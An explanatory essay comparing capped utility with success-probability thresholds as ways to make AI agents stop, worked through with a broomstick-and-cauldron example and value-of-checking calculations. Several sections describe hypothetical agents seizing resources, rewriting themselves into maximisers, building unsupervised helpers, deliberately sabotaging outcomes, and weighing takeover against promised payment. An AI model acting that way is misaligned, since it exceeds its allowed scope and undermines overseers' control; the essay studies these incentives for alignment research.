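# Capped Utility and Success-Probability Thresholds as Stopping Conditions for AI Agents

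## The two proposals and the terms needed to compare them

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Many of the goals people would give one are small, such as filling a container or fixing a bug. Even then, the agent can never be quite certain that it has finished, because it relies on sensor readings and memories that could be wrong. An agent that values success and has resources left over may therefore keep checking its work and adding safeguards long after a person would have stopped. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have discussed two remedies. Capped utility limits how much success can be worth to the agent. A success-probability threshold sets the chance of success, such as 95%, that counts as good enough.

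The standard example comes from Disney's film of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broomstick and orders it to fill a cauldron. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, turns the scene into a decision problem in which the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full at 1pm and 0 otherwise. The entry argues that a machine scored this way could keep pouring until the workshop floods, as the broomstick does in the film, because each further bucket makes it very slightly more likely that the cauldron is full enough. This could happen even though the task involves only one cauldron and one deadline, and a few buckets can earn the top score.

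### Utility, credence and expected utility

A utility is a number that records how good an outcome is for the agent making the choice. Agents rarely know which outcome an action will bring, so they have to weigh the possibilities. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it keeps the agent dry but gives them something to carry, which has utility 5 whatever the weather, so the expected utility is also 5. Leaving it at home has utility 10 if the sky stays clear and 0 if it rains, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. A maximiser chooses the option with the highest expected utility, and so takes the umbrella.

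The probabilities in such a sum can be objective chances, but decision theorists often read them as degrees of belief, or credences, which is the natural reading for a machine that acts on its own estimates. Credences can be badly wrong. For example, a broomstick with a jammed camera might have a credence of 0.99 that the cauldron is full when it is empty. Some of the disputes about thresholds are about whether the 95% is the objective chance that the cauldron is full or the broomstick's credence that it is.

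MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, sketches the program the broomstick would run. For each available action a, the program estimates E[U | a], the expected utility given that action, and it then picks an action that scores high. With only two possible scores the sum is short. If p is the probability that action a leaves the cauldron full, then

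E[U | a] = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Expected utility and the probability of success are the same number. A broomstick that maximises one maximises the other.

If the cauldron is either full or not, with no other outcomes, the size of the reward doesn't affect the broomstick's choices. A broomstick that gets a million for a full cauldron ranks its plans exactly as one that gets 1, so a smaller reward wouldn't make it more restrained. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, never changes which option is best. With two outcomes there is only one gap between utilities, and rescaling can make it any size. With three outcomes, the relative sizes of the gaps matter. If the encumbered walk is rated 4, the wet one 2 and the free, dry one 8, leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility,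 4.4 against 4, though the order of the outcomes is the same as before.

Only other things of value could restrain it, and its utility function contains none. MIRI contrasts this with a function closer to what Mickey cares about. That function assigns −10 to a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 to someone being killed, and it has many more terms that nobody has written down.

### A cap inside the average and a cap outside it

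Both remedies put a ceiling on something, and it is easy to take them for the same remedy. Write min(x, c) for the smaller of x and c. Capped utility is then

E[min(U, c)],

where the cap applies to each outcome before the averaging, so that no outcome can be worth more than c. A cap outside the expectation is

min(E[U], c),

where the averaging comes first. A single outcome may now be worth any amount, but once the average has reached c, nothing the agent does can raise the figure further.

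An agent described in Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* illustrates the difference between the two. It gets one unit of utility per paperclip, has a target of 9, and is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten. Its expected utility is then 0.9 × 10 = 9. With the cap outside the expectation, 9 is the highest value available. With the cap inside, ten paperclips count as 9, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the agent can still gain by becoming surer.

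A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that, under the outside cap, an agent can meet its target with a gamble that will almost certainly produce nothing. One chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips is enough, because the expected yield is ten. Under an inside cap, the same gamble is worth practically zero.

In the cauldron case, utility never exceeds 1, so there are no such jackpots. An inside cap at 1 therefore changes nothing, and the agent still maximises p. With an outside cap, where the threshold t replaces c, the agent maximises min(p, t).

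| Probability p that the cauldron is full | Cap inside: p | Cap outside, t = 0.95: min(p, t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.95 |

Lowering the inside cap doesn't reproduce the right-hand column. If c is 0.95, a full cauldron is worth 0.95 and expected utility is 0.95p, which still rises with p. To make extra probability worthless, the cap has to be applied after averaging. A broomstick that maximises min(p, t) is indifferent among all plans with a success probability above t, whether modest or extravagant, but below t it still prefers a 55% chance to a 50% one.

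### Where "good enough" comes from

The idea of settling for good enough is much older than the worry that AI agents won't stop. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon described a person selling a house who considers any offer above $15,000 satisfactory and any lower one unsatisfactory. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon 1978), describes such a person as searching until they find an option that meets their aspiration level, then taking it. Simon called this satisficing, and used it to explain how people choose when finding the best option would take more knowledge and calculation than they have.

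Unlike the broomstick, the house seller knows the outcome of accepting an offer, because the price is written on it. When the results of a choice are uncertain, Simon's earlier paper requires an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. No number of buckets meets that standard as long as a leak or a broken camera remains possible. An agent in the broomstick's position therefore also needs a standard for how much doubt it will tolerate.

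Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, name the two standards separately. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown average payoffs, like a row of slot machines. "Satisfaction" means the chosen option's average payoff is above a set level. "Sufficiency" means the agent is confident enough that the payoff is above that level. In the cauldron task, "at least 90% full" is a standard of satisfaction, "at least 95% probable" is a standard of sufficiency, and the two percentages are unrelated.

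The sufficiency standard determines whether the agent ever settles on an option. Reverdy and colleagues note that an agent that demands certainty never stops exploring, while one that tolerates some fixed amount of doubt settles on acceptable options after a finite time. This result is encouraging for thresholds, but it applies only partly to the cauldron, because each pull of a slot machine both earns a payoff and provides information about the machine, while the broomstick can do the two separately.

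### Checking and acting

A check is an act that gathers evidence on whether the task has succeeded, such as dipping a stick into the cauldron. Pouring another bucket makes success more likely. Both look like a failure to stop working, but they affect the probabilities differently.

Suppose the broomstick's credence that the cauldron is full is 0.90. Its dipstick reads "full" 99% of the time when the cauldron is full and 10% of the time when it isn't. The chance of a "full" reading is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.901, and after such a reading the credence rises to 0.891 / 0.901, or about 0.99. A "not full" reading lowers it to about 0.09. The average of the two credences, weighted by the probability of each reading, is still 0.90, because measuring the water doesn't change how much there is. Adding another bucket might raise the chance that the cauldron is full from 0.90 to 0.97 without giving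 the broomstick any new information.

So for a maximiser with the 0–1 utility, a check has value only if the result could change what the broomstick does next, for instance by sending it back to the well when the measuring stick shows too little water. A maximiser that keeps checking does so because it could still act on what it finds.

### Three uses of a threshold

"Get to 95%" can mean several things. The threshold can be a plan filter, applied before the work starts, so that the broomstick may carry out any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron by 1pm. It can be a stopping rule, applied during the work, so that the broomstick pours and checks until its credence that the cauldron is full reaches 0.95, then halts. Or it can be a credence goal, which defines what the agent values, so that the broomstick does whatever gives it the best chance of ending with a credence of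 at least 0.95.

These soon lead to different behaviour. Suppose "pour eight buckets, then quit" had a 96% chance of success when the broomstick chose it, but half of the last bucket spilled onto the floor. A broomstick that filtered its plans at the start and now just executes one will quit on schedule. Under the stopping rule, seeing the spill lowers its credence, perhaps to 0.90, and it carries on. If the broomstick instead has a credence goal, with the same credence of 0.90 and the same dipstick, a single dip has a 90.1% chance of raising its credence past 0.95. The check is therefore very valuable to this broomstick, although it was worth nothing to the maximiser and adds no water to the cauldron.

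Arbital's own proposal is a plan filter, in which the broomstick accepts any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. For this task, that means a 95% chance of success. This makes the broomstick a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option that meets a stated standard instead of looking for the best one. Asking the broomstick to "become 95% sure that the cauldron is full" is a different request, which could describe either a stopping rule or a credence goal.

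Much of the disagreement over whether thresholds work seems to come from confusing these uses with one another or with a cap on utility. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Arbital calls the 0–1 function a "satisficing utility function", although the broomstick that has it is a maximiser. Armstrong uses "satisficer" only for an agent content with a certain level of expected utility, and calls an agent content with a certain level of utility a maximiser with a bounded utility function.

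The post's main claim is that a satisficer able to rewrite itself would tend to become a maximiser. One reader objected that satisfaction belongs inside the utility function, which would remove the agent's incentive to convert. Armstrong replied that they agreed on how each kind of agent would behave and disagreed only about the meaning of "satisficer", and the reader accepted this. Another commenter used a third meaning, close to Simon's, in which a satisficer searches through possible actions and takes the first adequate one. That agent's choice depends on the order in which it considers the options, which neither capped formula captures.

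### The kinds of evidence

Arguments from decision theory show what an agent would do if it had exactly a given goal and reasoned well about it. They can show that an incentive to keep verifying exists or has been removed, but not whether any system people build has that goal. Proofs about agent designs apply to every agent that meets the specification, as long as their assumptions hold. Those assumptions often include a small world that the designer can describe completely.

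Training experiments test whether rewards can produce a threshold in a real network, such as a language model that should decline to answer when its confidence is below a level stated in the prompt. A positive result shows that the method worked for that model on those tasks. Observing current models provides the most direct evidence of how much they check and when they quit, but this evidence is the hardest to interpret. A model that stops after one test run may have something like a threshold, may have run short of budget, or may have learned from its training data how people finish a job. Its behaviour alone rarely shows which explanation is correct.

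## Why a cap on utility does not end the checking

The best-known argument that a limited goal won't limit an AI comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers an AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips, so that an extra paperclip adds no utility. Bostrom argues that the AI can never be completely sure the million exist, because it could have hallucinated them or have false memories of making them. It may therefore expect slightly more utility from continuing, and from building infrastructure to help it continue, than from halting. The number of paperclips hardly matters to the argument. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on how such projects could end in human extinction, gives the same argument for ten paperclips.

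A good designer would keep the doubt that this argument relies on. Cromwell's rule advises against giving a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after a letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a credence in light of evidence, because no evidence can change a credence of exactly 1. A broomstick that was certain the cauldron was full would stay certain even while looking at an empty one. Letting it round 0.9999 up to 1 would end the checking, but would also leave it unable to notice a leak.

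Doubt alone doesn't produce any action, so the argument also needs something useful for the agent to do, such as pouring another bucket. If there is always something more to do, Arbital argues, there could be an endless series of policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each more laborious than the last, with

E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < …

No policy in the series is the best one, so a maximiser goes as far along it as its strength allows.

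Arbital's *Mild optimization* makes the same case about an AI with the goal of painting one car pink, which ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance, however much more effort the first one takes. The entry adds that if for every plan there is a better one that uses one more erg of energy (a ten-millionth of a joule), the agent will use up all the energy in the universe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a similar example in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their AI makes extra sure that a car is red, then builds defences around it so that nobody can ever paint it blue.

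The argument depends mostly on the condition that an extra erg of effort would raise the probability of success. Cromwell's rule guarantees that there is room above 0.9999, but it doesn't guarantee that more effort would raise the probability any further. After twenty coats of pink paint, more paint may not help. Whether there is always a better plan that takes more effort depends on what the agent can still find out, what it can still fix, and whether the extra effort could do any harm.

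### What another check is worth

Since a check is worth only what the agent can do with the result, its value is easy to calculate. Suppose the broomstick has finished pouring and has a credence of 0.99 that the cauldron is full. Its check never raises a false alarm, and catches a real shortage 90% of the time. If it finds a shortage, the broomstick goes back to the well, and this repair works 99% of the time. The check therefore turns a failure into a success only if the cauldron isn't full, the check reveals it and the repair works. The chance of all that is

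0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.00891.

If the well has run dry, the last factor is 0 and the check is worthless, however unsure the broomstick is.

The check will usually pass, which raises the broomstick's credence to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1), or about 0.99899. A second check is then worth only about 0.0009. Each further pass cuts both the remaining doubt and the value of the next check to about a tenth.

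| Checks passed so far | Credence that the cauldron is full | Value of the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.0089 |
| 1 | 0.99899 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.999899 | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 0.9999899 | 0.000009 |

The right-hand column never reaches zero, so if checks are free and nothing else matters to the broomstick, it has a reason to make every one of them, as Bostrom's argument requires. But all the checks together can add at most 0.01 to its expected utility, because its initial doubt was only 0.01.

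The tenfold fall also assumes that the checks are independent, so that a second check has a 90% chance of catching what the first one missed. A bent dipstick might miss the same shortage every time. If all the misses come from faults like that, a second dip with the same stick adds nothing, and the broomstick needs a different instrument to learn more. Bostrom's AI is in a similar position, since it doubts its own perception and memory. Its next useful check might need new sensors, or more computing power to go back over old evidence. This seems to be the most plausible way for counting paperclips to lead to building infrastructure.

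### What makes the agent stop

Now let each check cost the broomstick an amount c, in the same units as its utility. With a credence of q, another check is worth making if (1 − q) × 0.9 × 0.99 is greater than c. The broomstick therefore stops once q reaches

q* = 1 − c / (0.9 × 0.99).

At c = 0.001, q* is about 0.99888. The broomstick starts with a success probability of 0.99, which is below q*, so it checks once. If the check passes, the probability rises to 0.99899 and the broomstick stops.

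| Cost of a check, c | Stopping point, q* | Checks made, if all of them pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98878 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.99888 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.999888 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999989 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | no limit |

Even a very small penalty per check is enough to stop the checking. Cutting the penalty from a thousandth to a millionth adds only three checks. At c = 0.001, the broomstick stops as if it had been given a success-probability threshold of 99.888%.

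The cost of checking, not the cap, makes the broomstick stop. The utility function has the same cap in every row of the table, including the last, where the checking never ends. The value of a success matters once there is a cost to compare it with. If a full cauldron were worth 0.1 instead of 1, a cost of 0.001 would be ten times as large relative to that value, and the broomstick wouldn't check at all.

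The formula compares stopping now with making exactly one more check and then stopping. This is called a one-stage look-ahead rule, and it can stop too early when a second or third check would have made continuing worthwhile. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on optimal stopping, proves that the rule is optimal in "monotone" problems with a last stage. A problem is monotone if, once the rule calls for stopping, it would also call for stopping at every later stage, whatever the agent observed. The cauldron fits this condition only roughly, because a failed check followed by a repair returns the credence to 0.99, where another check is worthwhile. Allowing for those later checks moves the stopping point at c = 0.001 from 0.99888 to 0.99889, and the broomstick still stops after one pass.

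The chapter applies the rule to proofreading, which resembles the cauldron task. A manuscript can't have fewer than zero misprints, so there is a limit to how good it can get, and no number of readings proves that it has got there. Each reading costs c₁ and each overlooked misprint costs c₂. The look-ahead rule is to stop when the expected number of misprints that the next reading would catch is no greater than c₁/c₂. Suppose the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, with mean λ, and each reading catches each remaining misprint with probability p. After n readings, the expected catch from one more is

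λp(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a proofreader expects ten misprints, has a 90% chance of catching each one on each reading, and considers an overlooked misprint a hundred times as bad as having to do another reading, the best number of readings is three. The proofreader can choose that number in advance because nothing found along the way changes it, a result that also appears in a paper on proofreading that Hardwick co-wrote. If readings had no downside, another one would always be worth doing.

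An agent without a cap might check less. Suppose the broomstick earned 1 for every full cauldron, without limit, and filling another took as much effort as a single check and had a 99% chance of success. Checking the first cauldron would be worth 0.0089 and filling a second would be worth 0.99, so the broomstick would move straight on. It would also keep filling cauldrons for as long as it could find water, which is the problem the cap was supposed to solve. But the cap also removes any gain from filling a second cauldron, so the broomstick can only gain by becoming more certain that the first one is full.

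The 0–1 function doesn't provide c, and neither does Arbital's 95% plan filter, which changes how the agent chooses but not its utility function, so c would have to come from somewhere else. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that it is worth the agent's while to pursue, which people often confuse. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many goals, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the probability of failure.

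Gallow also warns against assuming that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources at little cost to itself. A cost is something the agent doesn't want, so any estimate of its costs is partly a guess about its desires. For the same reason, it seems equally unsafe to assume that costs will restrain the agent. A broomstick that values only a full cauldron would not count the noise, the electricity bill or the wasted afternoon as costs, though people might.

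For that broomstick, the only thing that can count against an action is a lower chance of success. If each dip of the dipstick had a one-in-a-thousand chance of cracking the cauldron beyond repair, the broomstick would check once and then leave the cauldron alone, just as it does at c = 0.001. It would also have a reason to look for a dipstick less likely to crack the cauldron.

### Deadlines and repeated goals

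Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Gallow argues that it would be irrational for this agent to hoard resources or develop advanced technology, because that would only delay the delivery. But the agent could deliver the milk first and then convert the planet into computing hardware to confirm that it had done so. This is sometimes called the over-verification problem.

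Which side is right depends on what late milk is worth. Suppose its value halves with every hour of delay. A glance at the doorstep is useful because the agent can replace a missing carton before the milk loses much value. A day-long verification project could only yield milk worth 2⁻²⁴ of its original value, about six parts in a hundred million, and only if the first delivery had failed. That benefit is so small that even a tiny drawback would outweigh it. But an agent with nothing to lose by checking and nothing else to do could still gain from the project, so the rejoinder is logically correct.

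Of the proposals that keep the 0–1 utility, a fixed deadline comes closest to ending the checking. If the milk has to arrive within the next ten minutes, then after ten minutes the agent has either succeeded or failed. It can no longer fix a failure, so checking has no value.

A deadline limits how long the agent works but not how much it does in that time, and a more capable agent can do more in an hour. Arbital's broomstick has a 1pm deadline but still floods the workshop, because it does all its surplus pouring beforehand. Cromwell's rule also applies to the time, so the broomstick can't be certain that 1pm has passed. If it assigns a one-in-a-million chance that its clock is fast and 1pm hasn't come yet, another check keeps about a millionth of its earlier value, which any real downside to checking would outweigh. Yudkowsky and Soares's red car example has no deadline, and because the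 car has to stay red, there is always a possible future vandal to guard against.

A repeated goal arguably makes an agent more careful, though it might seem worse because it has no final deadline. If an AI has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year, seizing the world's resources to recount this year's batch might provoke people to resist or set off an unforeseen disaster, and either could ruin next year's production. After thousands of recounts, such trouble is surely more likely than a miscount.

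That seems right if the extra equipment serves only one year's count, but the AI could use the same equipment every year. *Superintelligence 12* notes that short time horizons make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable, which suggests that a goal recurring forever would make it more valuable. Suppose the equipment would remove a doubt of size ε in each of the next N years, while trying to seize it has a probability ρ of ending production for good. The gain is then about εN and the expected loss about ρN, so N cancels out and the AI holds back if ρ is larger than ε. The same condition would deter an AI with a single batch to make, as long as it could still lose that batch.

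### Competing goals

Most people don't spend an hour rechecking a locked door, partly because they have other things to do. For an agent that also has other things to do, c in the formula is an opportunity cost, the value of whatever the agent would otherwise have done with its time. If the broomstick also has to sweep the floor, each look into the cauldron takes time away from sweeping.

This works as long as sweeping remains worth doing. If the second goal also has a cap, sweeping adds less utility as the floor gets cleaner, and before long the best alternative to checking the cauldron is checking the floor. The broomstick could alternate between the two checks indefinitely as its doubts about both shrink. If the second goal has no cap, the broomstick eventually stops checking the cauldron because sweeping is worth more. But it then puts its spare effort into sweeping without limit, so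 the designer loses the restraint that the cap on the first goal was meant to provide.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar argument against the hope that an AI with many goals would eventually be content. In the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a person's desire for oxygen is easy to satisfy but the desire to make the world better is not, so a person with both desires can't be fully satisfied. By the same reasoning, one goal that the AI is never certain of having achieved is enough to keep it working. They add that an agent with plenty of resources often doesn't have to choose between its goals, just as humans destroyed chimpanzee habitat without giving up any of their existing territory.

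It would be a mistake to read this as a proof that no set of preferences could produce restraint.

A preference against using resources, or against disturbing the surroundings, would keep c above zero without directing the effort elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such a preference would hold up. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the same companion, they say the argument about adding up preferences simplifies a deeper one, which is that steering the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than steering it a little and taking care not to build anything that steers harder. They present this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem. Calculating the value of a check can't settle this claim, because it concerns which kinds of planner are likely to arise and last.

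### Why a capped agent has little to gain from gambles

Because little doubt remains, a capped agent will also take only small risks. Suppose the broomstick could halt now, with a credence of q that the cauldron is full, or try something drastic, such as seizing the town's waterworks. If the drastic plan works, the cauldron is certain to be full. If it fails, the townspeople smash the cauldron. The plan beats halting only if its chance of working is greater than q. After one passed check, q is 99.89%, so a risk of failure of about one in a thousand is enough to make halting the better choice. An uncapped broomstick that could gain a million cauldrons would accept a 1% chance of success, because the gamble is worth 10,000 cauldrons on average and halting is worth about one.

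Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) builds a safety proposal on a similar effect. It recommends training AIs to put less and less value on each extra unit of resources, ideally with a utility for wealth w of

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where a larger α makes the curve flatten sooner. The function approaches 1 without ever reaching it, so more money is always slightly better, whereas a second full cauldron adds nothing for the broomstick. With α at 0.01 and wealth in dollars, an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would rather have a 51% chance of receiving $394. The takeover is worth at most 0.5, and the payment is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), which is just above 0.5. An AI that valued resources in direct proportion to their amount would want more than half the universe. Even with α ten thousand times smaller, about $3.94 million would be enough.

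The bargain works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful AI might be too confident of winning for this to hold, and focuses mainly on deals with earlier, weaker systems.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* arrives at a similar condition. It proposes that developers give an AI things it wants that are easy to provide, such as a high score from a grader, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. In one version, the AI gets an outcome it values at 99% of the best one on offer. If it has no other unintended preferences, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 0.99 times its credence that the developers will keep their promise. With a credence of 0.95, that threshold is about 94%. According to the post, this probably wouldn't hold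 back AIs vastly more powerful than humanity.

Flattening the curve too much causes a different problem. Forethought points out that an overly risk-averse AI would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success when it could have cooperated for a 51% chance of $394. The 0–1 function is the extreme case because it values every success equally, so only the probability matters. A broomstick with that function wouldn't risk its one cauldron for a chance at a thousand, but it would take a neighbour's water without asking if asking made a full cauldron even slightly less likely. Some agent designs try to deter such acts by making the agent fear a large loss.

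A more capable agent's drastic plans are less likely to fail, which makes them more attractive. But the agent may also perceive more accurately and work more reliably, which leaves less doubt about its success for those plans to remove. The danger returns if the plans' risk of failure falls below that doubt, and the cap does not affect which of the two shrinks faster.

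## What a threshold on plans permits and fails to forbid

Arbital's plan filter lets the broomstick carry out any policy with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron by 1pm. Yudkowsky, who wrote the entry, judged that this finally makes the goal a limited one. The filter grades policies only as acceptable or unacceptable, so once a policy passes, extra work can't improve its grade. A few buckets and a little time are enough to meet the standard.

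Arbital qualifies this verdict with "so far as we know" and adds that a limited goal doesn't make the whole machine limited. If some part of the broomstick's program tries to use memory as efficiently as possible, that part has an open-ended goal, whatever threshold applies to filling the cauldron.

### Checking under the filter

Suppose that pouring six buckets gives the broomstick a 90% chance of success and pouring eight gives 96%. It can also use the check described earlier, which catches 90% of shortages and leads to a repair that works 99% of the time. Adding one check to the six-bucket plan raises its chance of success to

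0.90 + 0.10 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.9891.

| Plan | Chance of success | Passes at 0.95? |
|---|---|---|
| Six buckets | 0.90 | No |
| Six buckets, then one check | 0.9891 | Yes |
| Eight buckets | 0.96 | Yes |
| Eight buckets, then one check | 0.9956 | Yes |
| Eight buckets, then a thousand checks | Above 0.9999 | Yes |
| Flood the workshop | Above 0.9999 | Yes |

A check matters only if it raises a plan's success probability above the threshold, as it does for the six-bucket plan. The eight-bucket plan passes without one, so the broomstick has no reason to add any. The threshold therefore does better than the cap at removing the incentive to keep verifying. But it still permits the thousand checks, and it permits the flood. Arbital acknowledges this, and also that the broomstick could fill the cauldron on time and then destroy the world after 1pm.

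The filter also lets an agent do worse than it could. Arbital's *Other-izing*, an entry on the search for a better decision rule than maximising or satisficing, considers an agent that has a policy with an expected utility of 0.98. The agent could mix in a small chance of following a worthless policy and still pass. With a threshold of 0.95, the broomstick could deliberately smash the cauldron about 3% of the time, since 0.95 / 0.98 is about 0.969.

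### The tie-break decides the behaviour

With so many acceptable plans, the broomstick's behaviour depends on how it picks one. A commenter on Armstrong's 2015 post *Defining a limited satisficer* described a satisficer with three components: a function that scores solutions, a threshold, and the order in which the agent considers solutions. The threshold determines only which solutions are eligible, but anyone who knows all three components can work out exactly which one the agent will choose.

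The commenter called a satisficer well-behaved if it considers plans in order from the least effort and harm to the most. Such an agent, asked to keep a room at the right brightness, considers adjusting the curtains very early. It considers launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and a mission to destroy the sun comes so late that the agent will almost certainly never get to it. The ordering provides the safety, although people imagine something close to this when they hear that an agent will settle for 95%. An agent that had learned from people to think of buckets before floods would be safer for the same reason, whether its threshold was 95% or 99%.

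A random choice among acceptable outcomes is a less reassuring tie-break. *Parametrically retargetable decision makers tend to seek power* lists satisficers of this kind among the agents covered by a family of theorems about power-seeking. Suppose the broomstick can reach only outcome A if it stays in the workshop, but can reach B or C if it seizes the waterworks. If exactly one of the three outcomes is acceptable, reaching it requires seizing the waterworks in two of the three possible cases. If two or all three are acceptable, a random pick is still at least as likely to require seizing the waterworks as not.

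The theorems apply to most ways of assigning utilities to outcomes, so they don't determine what happens with a particular goal. For example, a broomstick can easily fill a cauldron without leaving the workshop. But the theorems do undermine the hope that settling for less favours modest plans by itself, because the threshold doesn't favour plans that stay in the workshop over plans that involve the waterworks.

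If no plan passes the threshold, the filter as stated gives the broomstick nothing to do. If the broomstick instead ranks plans by min(p, t), it looks for the plan with the highest p, exactly as a maximiser would. Another commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* pointed out that a satisficer could be calm until someone obstructs it. If a rival keeps draining the cauldron and the best available plan has a 90% chance of success, the broomstick will use everything it has against the rival. Armstrong agreed that a satisficer should not behave this way, and wanted one that would neither help a maximiser with the same goal very effectively nor resist an agent with the opposite goal much. Armstrong's *Creating a satisficer* (2015) proposes a design along these lines, whose satisficers would be "poor allies and weak enemies".

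### Becoming a maximiser also passes

The plan that has worried researchers most is one in which the satisficer stops being a satisficer. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* starts from the inequality

E(U | a U-maximiser exists) ≥ E(U | a U-satisficer exists).

A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so a maximiser should be at least as good for the utility function U, unless others punish agents for being maximisers. Suppose a satisficer has found a complicated strategy that would meet its target. Turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the strategy to its new self would also meet the target, and might be simpler.

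One reader asked why a satisficer would become a maximiser if its expected utility was already high enough. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would satisfy the requirement, whereas staying a satisficer might not. This answers only part of the question. If both options meet the requirement, the agent may convert under the inequality, but whether it does depends on how it breaks ties. The word "want" in the post's title is justified only if staying a satisficer would fall short.

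Merely permitting dangerous plans may be bad enough, and an agent can carry one out without rewriting itself. Another commenter thought the more common danger was that a satisficer would build a resource-gathering helper, which could keep going unsupervised after the satisficer was satisfied. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *Can we just make it lazy?*, a page of the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A very lazy person seems safe to be around until they see an easy way to create a much harder-working mind to do their work. Arbital adds that maximising can also occur in individual steps of an agent's reasoning, since at many of them taking the highest-ranked solution is as easy as taking a random good one.

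The inequality assumes a perfect maximiser, which nobody can build. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power to maximise over an exponentially large space of possible histories. In practice, a satisficer could only become an agent that searches harder, and harder searching can go wrong. But even an imperfect new agent passes the filter if it has a 95% chance of filling one cauldron.

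### Consistent but not stable

An agent's way of choosing is reflectively consistent if the agent would approve of building a successor that chooses in the same way. It is reflectively stable, as Yudkowsky defines it in *Reflective stability*, if the agent would build only successors that choose in that way. A broomstick with the 95% filter approves of building another broomstick with the same filter if it expects that one to succeed at least 95% of the time, but it also approves of building a maximising broomstick on the same condition. Satisficing is therefore consistent but not stable. A paperclip maximiser's goal is normally stable, because a successor with any other goal would make fewer paperclips.

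The practical worry is that an analysis of the first broomstick may not apply to its successors. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculated how bad this can get for a related agent, which accepts actions up to ε worse than the best one and can rewrite itself at any time. It can earn between 0 and 1 at each step, and it values each step at a fraction γ of the one before. After t steps, its worst-case loss of future value is

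min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ)).

With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the loss begins at 0.01 and grows about tenfold every 22 steps. By step 67 it has reached 10, the total value available. A self-rewrite that does its damage far in the future lowers today's discounted value very little, so it stays within the threshold. The ability to rewrite themselves did not increase losses for agents that had slightly wrong beliefs or goals but always took the action they judged best.

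Tětek and colleagues assume unlimited self-modification and no human correction, and stress that the formula is a worst case, not a forecast. Their agent also measures its allowance from the best available action, whereas Arbital's filter uses a fixed level. Still, the cauldron task has the same blind spot in a stronger form. Nothing that happens after 1pm affects U, so a rewrite whose harmful effects start at 1:01 uses up none of the broomstick's 5%.

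### The price of capping the average

The filter compares expected utility with a fixed level, so the cap applies to the average rather than to the utility of each outcome. For Armstrong's paperclip agent, the safe bet on ten paperclips and the astronomical gamble lie on a continuous range of acceptable bets. The agent can meet its target of 9 with a 9/N chance of making N paperclips, which is 0.9% for a thousand paperclips and nine in a million for a million. A filter on expected utility therefore admits reckless bids for enormous prizes whenever the utility function has no cap of its own.

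Using both caps fixes this. If the agent counts no more than ten paperclips and has a target of 9, it needs at least a 90% chance of making something. The cauldron's 0–1 utility already has an inside cap, so 0.95 works there as a threshold on probability.

Oddly, even with both caps, min(p, t) can score two plans equally but rank one above the other when both face the same added risk of failure. With t at 0.95, a plan that is certain to succeed and a plan with a 0.95 chance of success both score 0.95. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the broomstick gets to carry out its plan at all, and tails means certain failure. The plans' overall chances of success fall to 0.5 and 0.475. Both are below the threshold, where any increase in probability raises the score, so the first plan is now better.

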